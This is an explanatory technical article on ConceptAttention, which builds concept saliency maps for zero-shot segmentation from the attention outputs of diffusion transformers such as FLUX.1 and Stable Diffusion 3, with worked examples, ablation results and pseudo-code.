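# Concept saliency maps from the attention outputs of diffusion transformers

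## What is a concept saliency map, and what does a diffusion transformer compute?

A concept saliency map is a heat map over a picture that marks where a concept, usually a single word such as "dog" or "sky", appears. Its scores come from the internal computations of an image generator, a model that turns a written prompt into a picture. Making a map requires no further training of the generator and no example outlines of the object. Researchers use these maps to pick out objects in images and to study how the generators work. The second use is harder to justify, because a map can match the dog's outline even if the generator did not use the same information to draw the dog.

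The documentation of castorini's *What the DAAM*, an open-source program for making these maps, has a typical example. The program generates a picture from the prompt "A dog runs across the field", computes a map for the word "dog" and lays the map over the picture. The map is a grid of scores shown as colours, brighter where the score is higher, so a good map is bright on the dog and dark on the grass. The word "field" has its own map.

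That program works with an older type of generator. In *ConceptAttention*, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) made maps from FLUX.1, a newer model, including maps for words that were not in the prompt. For the prompt "A hot air balloon over a lake", the paper shows maps for "mountain" and "clouds" as well as "balloon". FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) are multimodal diffusion transformers (MM-DiTs), in which the words of the prompt and the pieces of the image exchange information in the same layers. A concept saliency map, or concept map for short, is computed from those layers.

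### From noise to picture

Both models start from random noise and remove it over several steps. In training, the developers take a picture x_0, draw random noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

z_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε

The number t is the noise level, or timestep. At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The model receives the mixture, the noise level and a caption, and learns to predict ε − x_0, the direction in which the mixture moves as t grows. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SD3, calls this direction the velocity. The velocity is constant along the path from picture to noise because the path is a straight line.

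Suppose one number in the picture is 2 and the matching noise is −1. At t = 0.75 the mixture is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.25, and the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. To go back to t = 0.5, the sampler subtracts 0.25 × (−3) from −0.25 and gets 0.5, which is what the formula gives for t = 0.5.

The sampler moves from noise to picture in short steps. One long step would be enough if the velocity were perfect, but a new image has no x_0 yet, and many pictures fit the prompt. From pure noise, the best prediction points towards the average of those pictures, which is a blur. After each short step, the model predicts again from a slightly clearer mixture. Esser and colleagues tested samplers with between 5 and 50 steps. Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX.1, trained its fast "schnell" version further so that it needs only one to four steps.

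The formula also works for real photographs. Helbling and colleagues tested their maps on real images by mixing each image with noise at a chosen t and running the network on the result.

### Patches and text tokens

Both models work on a compressed version of the image rather than directly on pixels. A separate network, the autoencoder, shrinks the image by a factor of eight in each direction and stores 16 numbers at each remaining position. The generator then groups these positions into two-by-two squares, and each square becomes one image patch. An image of 1024 by 1024 pixels becomes 128 by 128 positions and then 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in all, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. A concept map has one score per patch, so it is much coarser than the image, even if it looks smooth after software enlarges it.

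The prompt goes through text encoders, which split it into tokens (words or parts of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, Greenberg (2025) reconstructed the details for FLUX.1 from its public code because the developer had released no technical documentation. FLUX.1 takes up to 512 token vectors from T5, a Google language model, and one vector for the whole prompt from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. SD3 has 154 text positions, 77 from two CLIP encoders and 77 from T5. T5 processes the whole prompt at once, so its vector for "dog" already contains some information about the surrounding words.

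FLUX.1 then converts each patch and each text token into a vector of 3,072 numbers. For the large picture above and a full-length text input, the transformer processes 4,608 vectors.

### Inside a dual-stream block

An MM-DiT is a stack of blocks that update these vectors in sequence. A dual-stream block (often called "double-stream") keeps separate weights and separate running representations for text and image, and joins the two only in attention. Esser and colleagues chose this design because text and image vectors are quite different in kind.

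The block first normalises every vector, then rescales it by factors that depend on the noise level and on the CLIP vector for the whole prompt, so the same layer can behave differently early and late in generation. Next, three learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value, with one set of matrices for image patches and another for text tokens. The block uses one token's query and another's key to compute how much the first token draws on the second. The second token's value is the content that the first draws.

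Now the block puts text and image into one sequence. FLUX.1 also rotates the queries and keys according to each patch's place in the grid, which makes position count. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key (multiply the entries pair by pair and add up) gives a raw score. For each query, a function named softmax turns the raw scores into positive shares that add up to one. These shares are the attention weights. The attention output is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by those shares:

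o = softmax(qkᵀ)v

Implementations also divide the raw scores by the square root of the key's length, which Helbling and colleagues leave out of their notation.

In a simplified example, a patch on the dog's back can draw on only three tokens: another dog patch, a patch of grass and the word "dog". Their raw scores are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by the total to get attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three value vectors are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2), the attention output is about (2.8, 1.2). The attention weight between the patch and the word is a single number, 0.09, while the attention output is a vector with content from all three tokens. ConceptAttention compares these outputs, whereas older word maps use the weights.

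A real layer runs this calculation in parallel in several attention heads, each with its own shorter queries, keys and values. The largest SD3 model in the paper has 38 heads in each layer.

The block then splits the outputs back into text and image streams. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces computations inside FLUX.1 schnell, shows that each stream receives its share through a gate, a learned multiplier that depends on the noise level and the prompt. The block adds the result to what the stream already held. Each stream's own small feed-forward network then processes every token separately and adds a second update. *SHIFT* (2026), which steers FLUX.1 by changing its internal vectors, treats the two updates together as the block's total effect on each stream.

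In the joint step, patches and words each draw on both patches and words. After the first block, the vector for "dog" therefore depends on the picture as well as the sentence, and it keeps changing from block to block.

Esser and colleagues used this two-way exchange because it performed better in their comparison of several architectures trained on the same captioned images. One of the alternatives was a transformer in which the image patches received information from the text, but the text representation stayed fixed. The MM-DiT had a lower validation loss than that model, better image quality, and a closer match between image and caption.

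SD3 consists entirely of dual-stream blocks. FLUX.1 has 19 of them by Greenberg's count (Helbling and colleagues give 18), followed by 38 single-stream blocks, as *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) reports. A single-stream block applies the same weights to text and image and runs the feed-forward network alongside attention instead of after it. Attention is still joint, so these blocks also produce attention outputs, but Helbling and colleagues take their maps from the dual-stream blocks. After the last block, the model discards the text tokens and decodes the image patches into a picture.

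Black Forest Labs (2025) built the successor, FLUX.2, around a vision-language model with 24 billion parameters. Modular's published default configuration for FLUX.2 lists 8 dual-stream and 48 single-stream blocks, so a method that needs dual-stream blocks has less than half as many to use as in FLUX.1.

### Word maps before joint attention

The idea of reading a word's location from attention is older than these models. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used attention weights, which the generator computes anyway, to find which parts of a picture each word of the prompt influenced most. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, would have needed a separate backward pass for every pixel across all time steps. Changing the input did not work well either, because even minor changes produced very different images in the paper's pilot experiments.

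Tang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2, a U-Net, which shrinks the image representation in stages and then enlarges it again. In its cross-attention layers, the queries come from positions in the image and the keys and values come from the prompt, so each position divides its attention among the words only. To make a heat map for a given word, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps) collects the word's weights at all positions, enlarges the coarser grids to the size of the image, and sums them over heads, layers and time steps. To turn the heat map into a binary mask, it keeps the pixels that score at least a set fraction of the map's maximum. Tang and colleagues tried fractions of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

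DAAM counts every head equally. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) describes later, more selective work on U-Nets, in which researchers encoded a list of concept words, passed them through each head's key matrix and measured which heads responded to which concept. This is easy in a U-Net because the text vectors are the same at every layer, so a new word can go straight from the text encoder into any layer's key matrix without changing the picture.

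This shortcut doesn't work in an MM-DiT, because its later blocks take text vectors that have passed through all the earlier ones, and a word straight from the encoder has not. Adding the word to the prompt would fix that, but, as Helbling and colleagues point out, it would also change the picture. That leaves the raw cross-attention map, which is made directly from the attention weights between a prompt token and the patches, and so covers only words in the prompt. The weights also have a different meaning in an MM-DiT, since each patch divides its attention among thousands of other patches as well as the words. ConceptAttention can map words outside the prompt by adding concept tokens, which are extra text tokens that attend to the image but that neither the image nor the prompt tokens can attend to.

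### Scoring a map against a mask

Researchers usually judge a map by comparing it with a mask, an outline of the object that a person has drawn. The task is called zero-shot segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to a named class without having trained on any masks. To turn the map into a mask for this comparison, Helbling and colleagues mark every patch that scores above the map's mean when there is one object to find. When there are several classes, they give each patch to the concept with the highest score.

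This example uses a picture of ten patches, with a dog on patches 4 to 6. The scores are invented, and their mean is 0.375.

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "dog" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| True mask | – | – | – | dog | dog | dog | – | – | – | – |
| Mask from the map | – | – | – | – | dog | dog | dog | – | – | – |

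Accuracy is the share of patches (or pixels) labeled correctly. The map misses patch 4 and wrongly marks patch 7, so 8 of 10 patches are right and accuracy is 80%. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of patches in both masks divided by the number in at least one, so background patches in neither mask don't count. Patches 5 and 6 are in both masks and patches 4 to 7 are in at least one, so IoU is 2/4, or 50%.

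The gap between accuracy and IoU grows as the object shrinks. If the dog covers one of the ten patches and the map marks nothing, accuracy is 90% and IoU is zero. On a full grid of 4,096 patches, an empty mask is 98.4% accurate if the dog fills an eight-by-eight square. Helbling and colleagues call accuracy alone insufficient because object and background take up very unequal shares of their test images.

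Mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average of such overlaps, but papers differ in what they average over. Tang and colleagues average over pairs of predicted and true masks, one pair for each object. Other evaluations average over classes, and some count the background as a class, which can raise the score of a bad map. For example, the empty mask for the one-patch dog has an IoU of 0 for the dog and 90% for the background, so its mIoU is 45% even though it misses the dog entirely. Two mIoU figures are comparable only if they use the same averaging rule.

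All these numbers also depend on the threshold. If the threshold in the table were 0.3 instead of the mean, the map would mark patches 4 to 7, and accuracy would rise to 90% and IoU to 75%, even though the scores would be unchanged. Average precision doesn't depend on a threshold because it uses only the order of the scores. It ranks the patches from highest score to lowest, calculates at each true dog patch the share of patches so far that are dog, and averages those shares. In the table the dog patches rank first, second and fourth, so the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and their average is about 92%. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of average precision over images or classes. A map can have a high mAP and a poor mIoU if it ranks the patches well but the threshold is in the wrong place.

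The true mask is a person's judgement and can be disputed. In one example from Helbling and colleagues, the annotator marked the part of a dog between its ears and its body, but the saliency map left it out. Helbling and colleagues attribute such cases partly to the ambiguity of the task and partly to the limits of human annotation. The metrics count the disagreement as the map's error whatever the cause.

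## How does ConceptAttention turn a word into a map?

ConceptAttention runs each listed word through the image generator as an extra text token. In every dual-stream block, the token takes in information from the image, and the method compares the result with each image patch's result from the same block. Patches that match the word closely appear bright on that word's map. Helbling and colleagues described the method in a February 2025 preprint. The July 2025 version, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, compares it with 15 rival methods instead of 11 and also applies it to video.

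The user supplies the list of words. In the public demo on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the prompt "A dog by a tree" comes with the default concepts "dog", "grass", "tree" and "background". The demo returns one map for each concept.

### From a word to a concept token

T5, the language model that encodes the prompt, also turns each concept into a vector c. Each concept should be a single T5 token, so Helbling and colleagues shortened class names such as "Maltese dog" to "dog" in their tests. A T5 vector has 4,096 numbers, according to Black Forest Labs' configuration file for FLUX.1 schnell, and the generator converts it to a vector of 3,072 numbers.

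At each dual-stream block, the method normalises the concept vectors and multiplies them by three matrices to get queries, keys and values. In the notation of Helbling and colleagues:

q_c = Q_p c

k_c = K_p c

v_c = V_p c

The subscript p stands for "prompt". The block already uses these matrices for the words of the prompt, so ConceptAttention has no weights of its own.

Each concept token then attends to all the image patches and all the concept tokens, including itself. If k_xc is the combined list of patch keys and concept keys, and v_xc is the matching list of values, the attention output of the concepts is

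o_c = softmax(q_c k_xcᵀ) v_xc

Suppose a picture has just two patches, one of dog and one of grass, and the concept list is "dog" and "grass". Suppose also that the query for the concept "dog" scores 2 with the dog patch, 0 with the grass patch, 1 with its own key and 0 with the key for the concept "grass". Softmax turns these scores into attention weights of about 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08. The attention output for "dog" is then mostly the dog patch's value vector, with about a fifth coming from the concept's own value vector. In a real picture, the weights are spread over 4,096 patches, so a typical weight is far smaller.

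This list of keys doesn't include the words of the prompt, so a concept token can't attend to them directly. Some of their content still reaches it, because the concept token attends to the image patches, which attend to the prompt. During the generator's training, each text token could attend to the whole prompt as well as the picture, so ConceptAttention uses the text matrices slightly differently from how they were trained.

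After attention, the method updates the concept vector so that it suits the next block:

c ← c + α₁ P o_c

c ← c + α₂ MLP((1 + γ) norm(c) + β)

The arrow means "replace with". P is the matrix that projects attention outputs back into the text stream, MLP is the text stream's feed-forward network, and "norm" is a layer normalisation. The block's modulation layer supplies the gates α₁ and α₂, the scale γ and the shift β. All the learned parameters are again the same ones used for the prompt.

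The update lets ConceptAttention map a new word in the later blocks, where a vector straight from T5 would be in the wrong form. A concept token goes through the same sequence of transformations as the prompt's tokens, so at block 12, for example, it has roughly the form of a text token at that block.

### Why the picture stays the same

Attention in ConceptAttention runs one way:

| Token | Attends to image patches | Attends to prompt tokens | Attends to concept tokens |
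|---|---|---|---|
| Image patch | yes | yes | no |
| Prompt token | yes | yes | no |
| Concept token | yes | no | yes |

For image and prompt, the calculation is the same as in the unmodified generator:

o_x, o_p = softmax(q_xp k_xpᵀ) v_xp

Here o_x stands for the attention outputs of the patches and o_p for those of the prompt tokens. The formula contains no concept keys or values, and the concepts have their own running representation that only they use, so they cannot affect the picture. The same prompt and starting noise give the same picture whatever words the user lists.

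The patches must not attend to the concept tokens at all, because even a little attention would change the picture. The patch on the dog's back in the earlier example had attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for three tokens with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. If a concept token is added with a raw score of 1, the four weights become 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20. Each original weight falls by about a fifth, so the patch's output would change even if the concept's value vector were all zeros. The next block would then receive a different representation of the patch, and the difference would carry through to the final picture.

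One-way attention also means that a concept doesn't have to be in the prompt, since a concept token for "grass" can only respond to grass already in the image.

The Hugging Face demo computes an attention-weight map for every concept alongside the ConceptAttention maps, but it shows a blank square in place of the attention-weight map if the word is not in the prompt. According to a comment in the code, such a map would exist only because of ConceptAttention's own attention mechanism. So the added tokens let the method map words that are not in the prompt, and a researcher could use them with attention weights too. Whether attention outputs make better maps than weights is a separate question.

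The extra tokens add little computation. With a full-length prompt and a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, each attention head in FLUX.1 compares 4,608 queries with 4,608 keys, or about 21 million pairs. Four concept tokens add 4 × 4,100 = 16,400 pairs, which is less than 0.1% of that. The patches do not depend on the concept list, so the generator needs to process the picture only once. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), which builds on the method, gets maps for many subsets of a concept list from a single forward pass.

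### From attention outputs to shares

Each block has now produced one attention output for every patch and one for every concept. ConceptAttention takes the dot product of each patch's output with each concept's output, and then applies softmax over the concepts:

φ(o_x, o_c) = softmax(o_x o_cᵀ)

The method uses the attention outputs from before the projection P. In FLUX.1, each output consists of 24 pieces of 128 numbers, one from each attention head, so the dot product between a patch's output and a concept's output is the sum of their dot products in all 24 heads.

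To show the arithmetic for a single patch, we can use an attention output of (1.5, 0.5), with two numbers instead of 3,072, and the list "dog", "grass" and "sky".

| Concept | Attention output | Dot product with the patch | e to that power | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 |
| grass | (0, 2) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| sky | (−1, 3) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The powers add up to 23.80, and each concept's share is its power divided by that total. The patch gets 0.84 on the map for "dog", 0.11 on the map for "grass" and 0.04 on the map for "sky". Repeating this for all 4,096 patches fills in the three maps.

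This softmax normalizes scores across the listed concepts at each patch, so the scores at a patch add up to one, but one concept's scores across the whole map have no fixed total. It is easy to confuse with the softmax inside attention, which normalizes a concept token's attention over the patches and other concepts.

The shares depend only on the differences between the scores. If the patch had scored 13, 11 and 10 instead of 3, 1 and 0, its shares would be the same. This removes one source of error, since some patches may score high for every word on the list. Helbling and colleagues found that the softmax raised mIoU from 65.0% to 71.0% on the ImageNet-Segmentation benchmark. But the softmax also discards how high the scores were, so a patch that matches "dog" poorly can get the same share as one that matches it well, if its scores for the other words are lower by the same amounts. The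 map for a word therefore depends on which other words are on the list.

Doubling the scores to 6, 2 and 0 raises the share for "dog" from 0.84 to 0.98, so longer output vectors give maps with more contrast.

Softmax divides each concept's exponentiated score by the sum over all listed concepts, so with only one concept, every patch would get a share of one and the map would be uniform. In this case, the Hugging Face demo switches the softmax off and shows the raw dot products. In their single-object tests, Helbling and colleagues always listed the object's name with alternatives such as "background", "grass" and "sky".

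### Averaging over blocks

Every dual-stream block produces its own set of maps, and ConceptAttention averages them after softmax, so a block with very large dot products cannot outweigh the rest. Suppose the patch above has shares of 0.84 for "dog", 0.11 for "grass" and 0.04 for "sky" in one block, and raw scores of 0, 1 and 0 in another. Softmax turns the second block's scores into shares of about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, so the averages are 0.53, 0.35 and 0.13. Averaging the raw scores first would give 1.5, 1 and 0, which softmax would turn into a larger lead for "dog" over "sky".

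In short pseudo-code, the whole method for one pass through the generator is:

```
c = text_input(T5(concepts))               # one vector per concept
maps = []

for block in dual_stream_blocks:
    # image and prompt: same as in the original model
    o_x, o_p = joint_attention(image, prompt)

    # concepts: text weights, one-way attention
    q_c, k_c, v_c = text_qkv(norm(c))
    keys   = concat(k_x, k_c)              # patches and concepts
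    values = concat(v_x, v_c)
    o_c = softmax(q_c @ keys.T / sqrt(d)) @ values

    # one share per patch and concept
    if block in chosen_blocks:
        maps.append(softmax(o_x @ o_c.T, over="concepts"))

    # prepare the concepts for the next block
    c = c + alpha1 * P(o_c)
    c = c + alpha2 * MLP((1 + gamma) * norm(c) + beta)
    image, prompt = usual_update(image, prompt, o_x, o_p)

concept_maps = mean(maps)
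```

The line that computes o_c divides the raw scores by the square root of d, the length of a key in one head, before softmax, as usual. The pseudo-code in the appendix of Helbling and colleagues applies the scale factor after softmax. This is probably a mistake, since the text matrices come from a model that scales first. Keys in FLUX.1 have 128 numbers per head, so the divisor is about 11.3. Raw scores of 22.6 and 0 become 2 and 0 after scaling, and softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Without scaling before softmax, the first token would get nearly all the attention.

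Helbling and colleagues write that they use the last 10 of 18 dual-stream layers, but the model has 19, according to both the configuration file from Black Forest Labs and AMD's *Flux architecture deep dive*. The Hugging Face demo numbers the blocks from 0 to 18, so the paper's figure may come from reading the last block's number as a count. By default the demo averages nine blocks, 10 to 18, rather than ten. The difference probably has little effect on a map, but it matters when comparing results by layer, because "layer 18" in later work is the last dual-stream block rather than one past the end.

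### Generated pictures and photographs

FLUX.1 runs its network once for each sampling step when it generates a picture, and the network can process the concept tokens at every step. The program stores the attention outputs and builds the maps at the end. The Hugging Face demo generates a picture in four steps and by default builds the maps from only the last two, when the picture has already taken shape. If the steps are evenly spaced, the inputs to those two steps have noise levels of 0.5 and 0.25.

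A photograph has no sampling steps, so Helbling and colleagues compress it with the autoencoder and add noise. In their benchmark tests they used timestep 500 out of 1,000, which is halfway between a clean picture and pure noise. Adding some noise gave better maps than adding none, and it makes the input resemble the model's training inputs.

The network then predicts the direction from picture to noise, as it would during generation. ConceptAttention uses the attention outputs that the dual-stream blocks produce along the way, not the prediction itself. One pass is enough for a map. The outputs vary slightly with the random noise, and the demo uses four noise samples per photograph by default.

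A photograph also has no prompt. *RefAM* (2025), which presents a rival method for finding objects from descriptions, notes that ConceptAttention can run with the source prompt or an empty one. In the demo, the prompt for a photograph is optional, and the program uses an empty one if the user leaves the field blank. With an empty prompt, no caption names the dog, so the concept tokens get all their information from the picture and from each other.

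The two procedures measure different things. During generation, the patches come from the model's own earlier predictions, guided by the prompt, and the map uses vectors from the run that produced the picture. The model had no part in producing a photograph, so the map can only reflect how the model represents it. If a user saved a picture that FLUX.1 generated and fed it back in like a photograph, the new map might not match the one from the original run, because the network would start from the finished picture and fresh noise, perhaps without the prompt.

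### What the concept tokens need to attend to

To test which parts of the concept tokens' attention matter, Helbling and colleagues compared four variants that differ in what those tokens can attend to. They used ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs from 445 categories. Most of the photographs show one central object with a hand-drawn mask. The program was told which object to look for, so the test measured only how well the map located it.

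| Concept tokens attend to | Accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 52.6% | 35.7% | 70.2% |
| concepts only | 51.7% | 34.9% | 69.4% |
| image only | 76.5% | 62.0% | 86.7% |
| image and concepts | 83.1% | 71.0% | 90.5% |

Letting the concept tokens attend to the image makes by far the largest difference, adding 26 points of mIoU. Without this attention, the tokens go through the blocks with no information about the image, and accuracy is close to 50%. Random scores would do about as well, because a threshold near their mean would mark half the patches, and half of all patches would be classified correctly whatever the size of the object.

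Attention among the concepts lowers mIoU by about one point on its own, but adds nine when combined with attention to the image. Helbling and colleagues suggest that it allows the concepts to "repel from each other", so that two concepts do not end up with the same content. The ablation can't confirm this because it measures the quality of the maps, not the distance between concept vectors.

One reason to doubt the simplest form of this explanation is that an attention output is a weighted average. A token for "dog" that attends to "grass" takes in some of the value vector of "grass", and averaging alone would make the two more alike. Any repulsion would have to come from the learned matrices or the feed-forward network, which can transform the contribution from "grass" so that it moves "dog" away from "grass".

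The nine points could also have a simpler cause. A concept token that attends to the concepts also attends to itself. In the earlier example with two patches, the token for "dog" took 22% of its output from its own value vector. If it could attend only to the image, its weights would be 0.88 for the dog patch and 0.12 for the grass patch, and the word would affect the output only through these weights. Some of the improvement may therefore come from keeping the word's own content in the output, not from the other concepts. A fifth variant, in which each concept attends to the image and itself but not to the other concepts, would separate the two explanations.

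## Why can attention outputs locate a concept better than attention weights?

Each dual-stream block produces attention weights, value vectors and attention outputs, and any of the three can be used to build a saliency map. Helbling and colleagues compared all three kinds of map on FLUX.1 schnell with the ImageNet-Segmentation photographs. The weight map scores a patch by the dot product of the concept's query and the patch's key. The value map uses the dot product of the concept's and the patch's value vectors, and the output map, which is the one ConceptAttention uses, takes the dot product of their attention outputs.

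| Map | Softmax over concepts | Accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights | no | 66.6% | 49.9% | 73.2% |
| weights | yes | 74.9% | 59.9% | 87.2% |
| values | no | 45.9% | 29.8% | 65.8% |
| values | yes | 45.8% | 29.7% | 39.6% |
| outputs | no | 78.8% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| outputs | yes | 83.1% | 71.0% | 90.5% |

The output map did best on all three measures, with or without the softmax. The softmax added 10 points of mIoU to the weight map and 6 to the output map, so it narrowed the gap between them from 15 points to 11.

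The restriction of raw cross-attention maps to words in the prompt can't explain this gap, because all three maps used the same concept vectors.

With the softmax, the weight map scores 11 points lower than the output map on mIoU but only 3 points lower on mAP. Since mAP depends only on the order of the scores, the weight map must rank the patches almost as well as the output map. Its masks are worse partly because the test keeps only the patches that score above each map's mean. Suppose a dog covers four of eight patches, and a map gives those four 0.60, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12 and each background patch 0.01. The ranking is perfect, so average precision is 100%. But the mean is 0.125, so the mask contains only one dog patch and IoU is 25%. On single-object photographs from PascalVOC, another standard benchmark, the weight map scored only 1 point lower on mAP but 22 points lower on mIoU.

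A better threshold might therefore close part of the gap, but probably not all of it. In a test on PascalVOC photographs with several classes, Helbling and colleagues assigned each patch to its highest-scoring concept, which requires no threshold. The output map still had an mIoU of 51.4%, compared with 27.0% for the weight map.

### What the output score measures

An attention output is a weighted average of value vectors. Let a_i be the attention weight that a patch gives to token i, and b_j the weight that the concept gives to token j. Then

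o_x = Σ_i a_i v_i

o_c = Σ_j b_j v_j

and the dot product of the two is

o_x · o_c = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_i · v_j)

Each term pairs one token that the patch attends to with one that the concept attends to. The term is large if both weights are large and the two value vectors point in a similar direction. The score is therefore high when the patch and the concept gather similar content, even if neither attends to the other. The full score is the total of these sums over all 24 attention heads.

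The weight map uses only b_x, the weight that the concept gives to the patch itself. The output score would reduce to b_x if the patch attended only to itself and the value vectors all had length one and were perpendicular to each other, meaning that the patches had nothing in common.

A picture of four patches shows the difference. Two are dog (the head and the body) and two are grass. The concept "dog" has an attention weight of 0.7 on the head and 0.1 on each of the other three patches. Dog patches have the value vector (1, 0) and grass patches have (0, 1). Each patch puts 0.9 of its attention on patches of its own kind and 0.1 on patches of the other kind.

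The attention output for "dog" is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2). The output score for the head is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

| Patch | Weight from "dog" | Patch's attention output | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| head | 0.7 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.74 |
| body | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.74 |
| grass | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.26 |
| grass | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.26 |

The weight map doesn't distinguish the body from the grass, and a threshold at the mean would leave only the head in the mask. The output map gives the body the same score as the head, because the body's content resembles the content from the head in the output for "dog". This would still work if the attention weights for "dog" were zero on the body and 0.8 on the head.

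In the example, the body and head patches have the same value vector and attend to each other, and either link alone would be enough to match the body to "dog". If each patch attended only to itself, the shared value vector would be the only link, and the dog patches would score 0.8 and the grass patches 0.2. If instead all four value vectors were perpendicular, but each patch split its attention as before (0.45 to each patch of its own kind and 0.05 to each of the others), the dog patches would score 0.37 and the grass patches 0.13. The body would then match "dog" because both the body and "dog" attend to the head.

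Measurements in *AnchorDiff* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) help show which link matters more in practice. The paper tested the Stable Diffusion 3 family on 1,272 images, each containing two or three similar-looking objects. The attention weight between two patches averaged 0.0218 for neighbours and 0.000086 for patches more than 16 steps apart on the 64-by-64 grid, about 250 times less. A patch on a dog's head therefore gives almost no weight to any single patch on its tail.

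Distant patches can still have similar attention outputs. Zhang and Zhang compared patches by cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. For two patches of the same object, the average similarity was 0.79 between their outputs but only 0.22 between their attention weights, taken as a list over all patches. This suggests that patches of one object have similar outputs mainly because the value vectors they combine are similar. The contrast is weaker than in the example, however, because the average output similarity was still 0.42 between an object patch and a background patch, and 0.67 between patches of two look-alike objects.

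The output map also depends on the concept attending to the right place. If "dog" gave 0.7 of its attention to one grass patch and 0.1 to each of the other three patches, its output would be (0.2, 0.8). Both grass patches would then score 0.74 and both dog patches 0.26. This mistake would highlight one wrong patch in the weight map, but both grass patches in the output map.

Such mistakes seem to be fairly rare. Zhang and Zhang added concept tokens in the same way as ConceptAttention and checked whether the patch with the highest attention weight, averaged over all layers, lay inside the right object. It did in 89% of 2,842 cases on SD3 and in 90% on SD3.5, even though every image contained a look-alike. Attention weights are good at finding one point on an object, but their main weakness is covering the rest of it. AnchorDiff takes only this point from the concept's weights, then spreads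 to patches that have similar outputs and also distribute their own attention over the image in a similar way.

### Why value vectors alone fail

The value map scores a patch by v_x · v_c. The output score would equal this if the patch and the concept each attended only to themselves. The map's accuracy was 46%, slightly below the roughly 50% expected from random scores.

A likely reason is that the block computes a patch's value vector with its image matrix and a concept's value vector with its text matrix. During training, the model compares queries with keys, so it learns to make their dot products meaningful. It only averages value vectors and never compares them with each other, so nothing in training makes the value of the word "dog" resemble the values of dog patches.

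Two dog patches, by contrast, have similar representations, and the block multiplies both by the same matrix, so their value vectors are also similar. Most of the useful terms in the output score are probably products of one patch's value and another's. The concept's query attends to some dog patches, and the dot product is then high for other patches with similar content, so the score depends little on the word's own value vector.

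The ablation of the concept tokens' attention supports this. When the concept tokens could attend only to each other, their outputs were averages of text values, with nothing from the image. The map made from these outputs had an mIoU of 34.9%, close to the value map's 29.7%.

The value map's mAP fell from 65.8% to 39.6% when Helbling and colleagues added the softmax over concepts. The softmax removes whatever a patch's scores share across all the listed words. The raw value scores therefore probably ranked patches modestly well because of something about the patches that had little to do with the word. Object patches might have longer value vectors than background patches, for example.

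Some later papers call the space that ConceptAttention uses the "output (value) space", which obscures the difference between outputs and values. An output is an average of values, so both kinds of vector have the same number of dimensions. But the averaging adds image content to the concept's vector, and the mIoU scores of maps made from outputs and from values differ by 41 points. *MMDiff* (2026), which reuses the method to guide tasks such as segmentation, describes the space more exactly, contrasting the attention output space with the query-key space of traditional cross-attention maps.

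### What the derivation leaves unexplained

Another result from the same ablation fits this account less well. When concept tokens attended only to the image, the output map had an mIoU of 62.0%, just two points above the weight map, and a slightly lower mAP. The outputs in this version consisted entirely of patch values, so it should have kept most of the advantage if comparing patch content with patch content were the whole explanation. The comparison is not quite fair, because the weight map presumably came from concept tokens that could also attend to each other. A weight map from concept tokens that attended only to the image might have scored lower too, but Helbling and colleagues do not report one.

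Attention among the concepts could help in two ways. It adds text values to the concept's output in the same block, but the failure of the value map suggests that these contribute little to the score. It also changes the concept vector passed to the next block, and therefore the next query. A better query would direct the concept's attention to better patches, which would improve weight maps as well as output maps. If that is the main effect, it doesn't fully explain the 11-point gap between the two kinds of map.

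Scoring two maps that each omit part of the formula on the same photographs would show how much each part contributes. The product v_x · o_c uses the concept's attention but not the patch's, and Σ_i a_i b_i uses both sets of weights but not the values. Anyone with the stored vectors could compute both maps without running the generator again.

### The length of the value vectors

Researchers had noticed the limits of attention weights in other transformers well before ConceptAttention. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that a token's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the vector that the layer multiplies by that weight. The paper proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a token with an attention weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length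 20 contributes a vector of length 2, which is twice as long as the contribution from a token with a weight of 1.0 and a value vector of length 1.

A researcher could apply the same correction to a concept map by multiplying each patch's weight by the length of its value vector. The result would lie between a weight map and an output map. But it would not solve the problem in the four-patch example, where every value vector has length one and the body would still score 0.1, the same as the grass. The output map works in that example because it also uses the direction of the vectors.

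The length of the value vectors may matter more for the balance between attention heads. A simple average of attention weights counts every head equally. The output score adds up the heads' dot products, so a head whose value vectors are three times as long counts nine times as much. This would help if the heads with long value vectors also located objects well.

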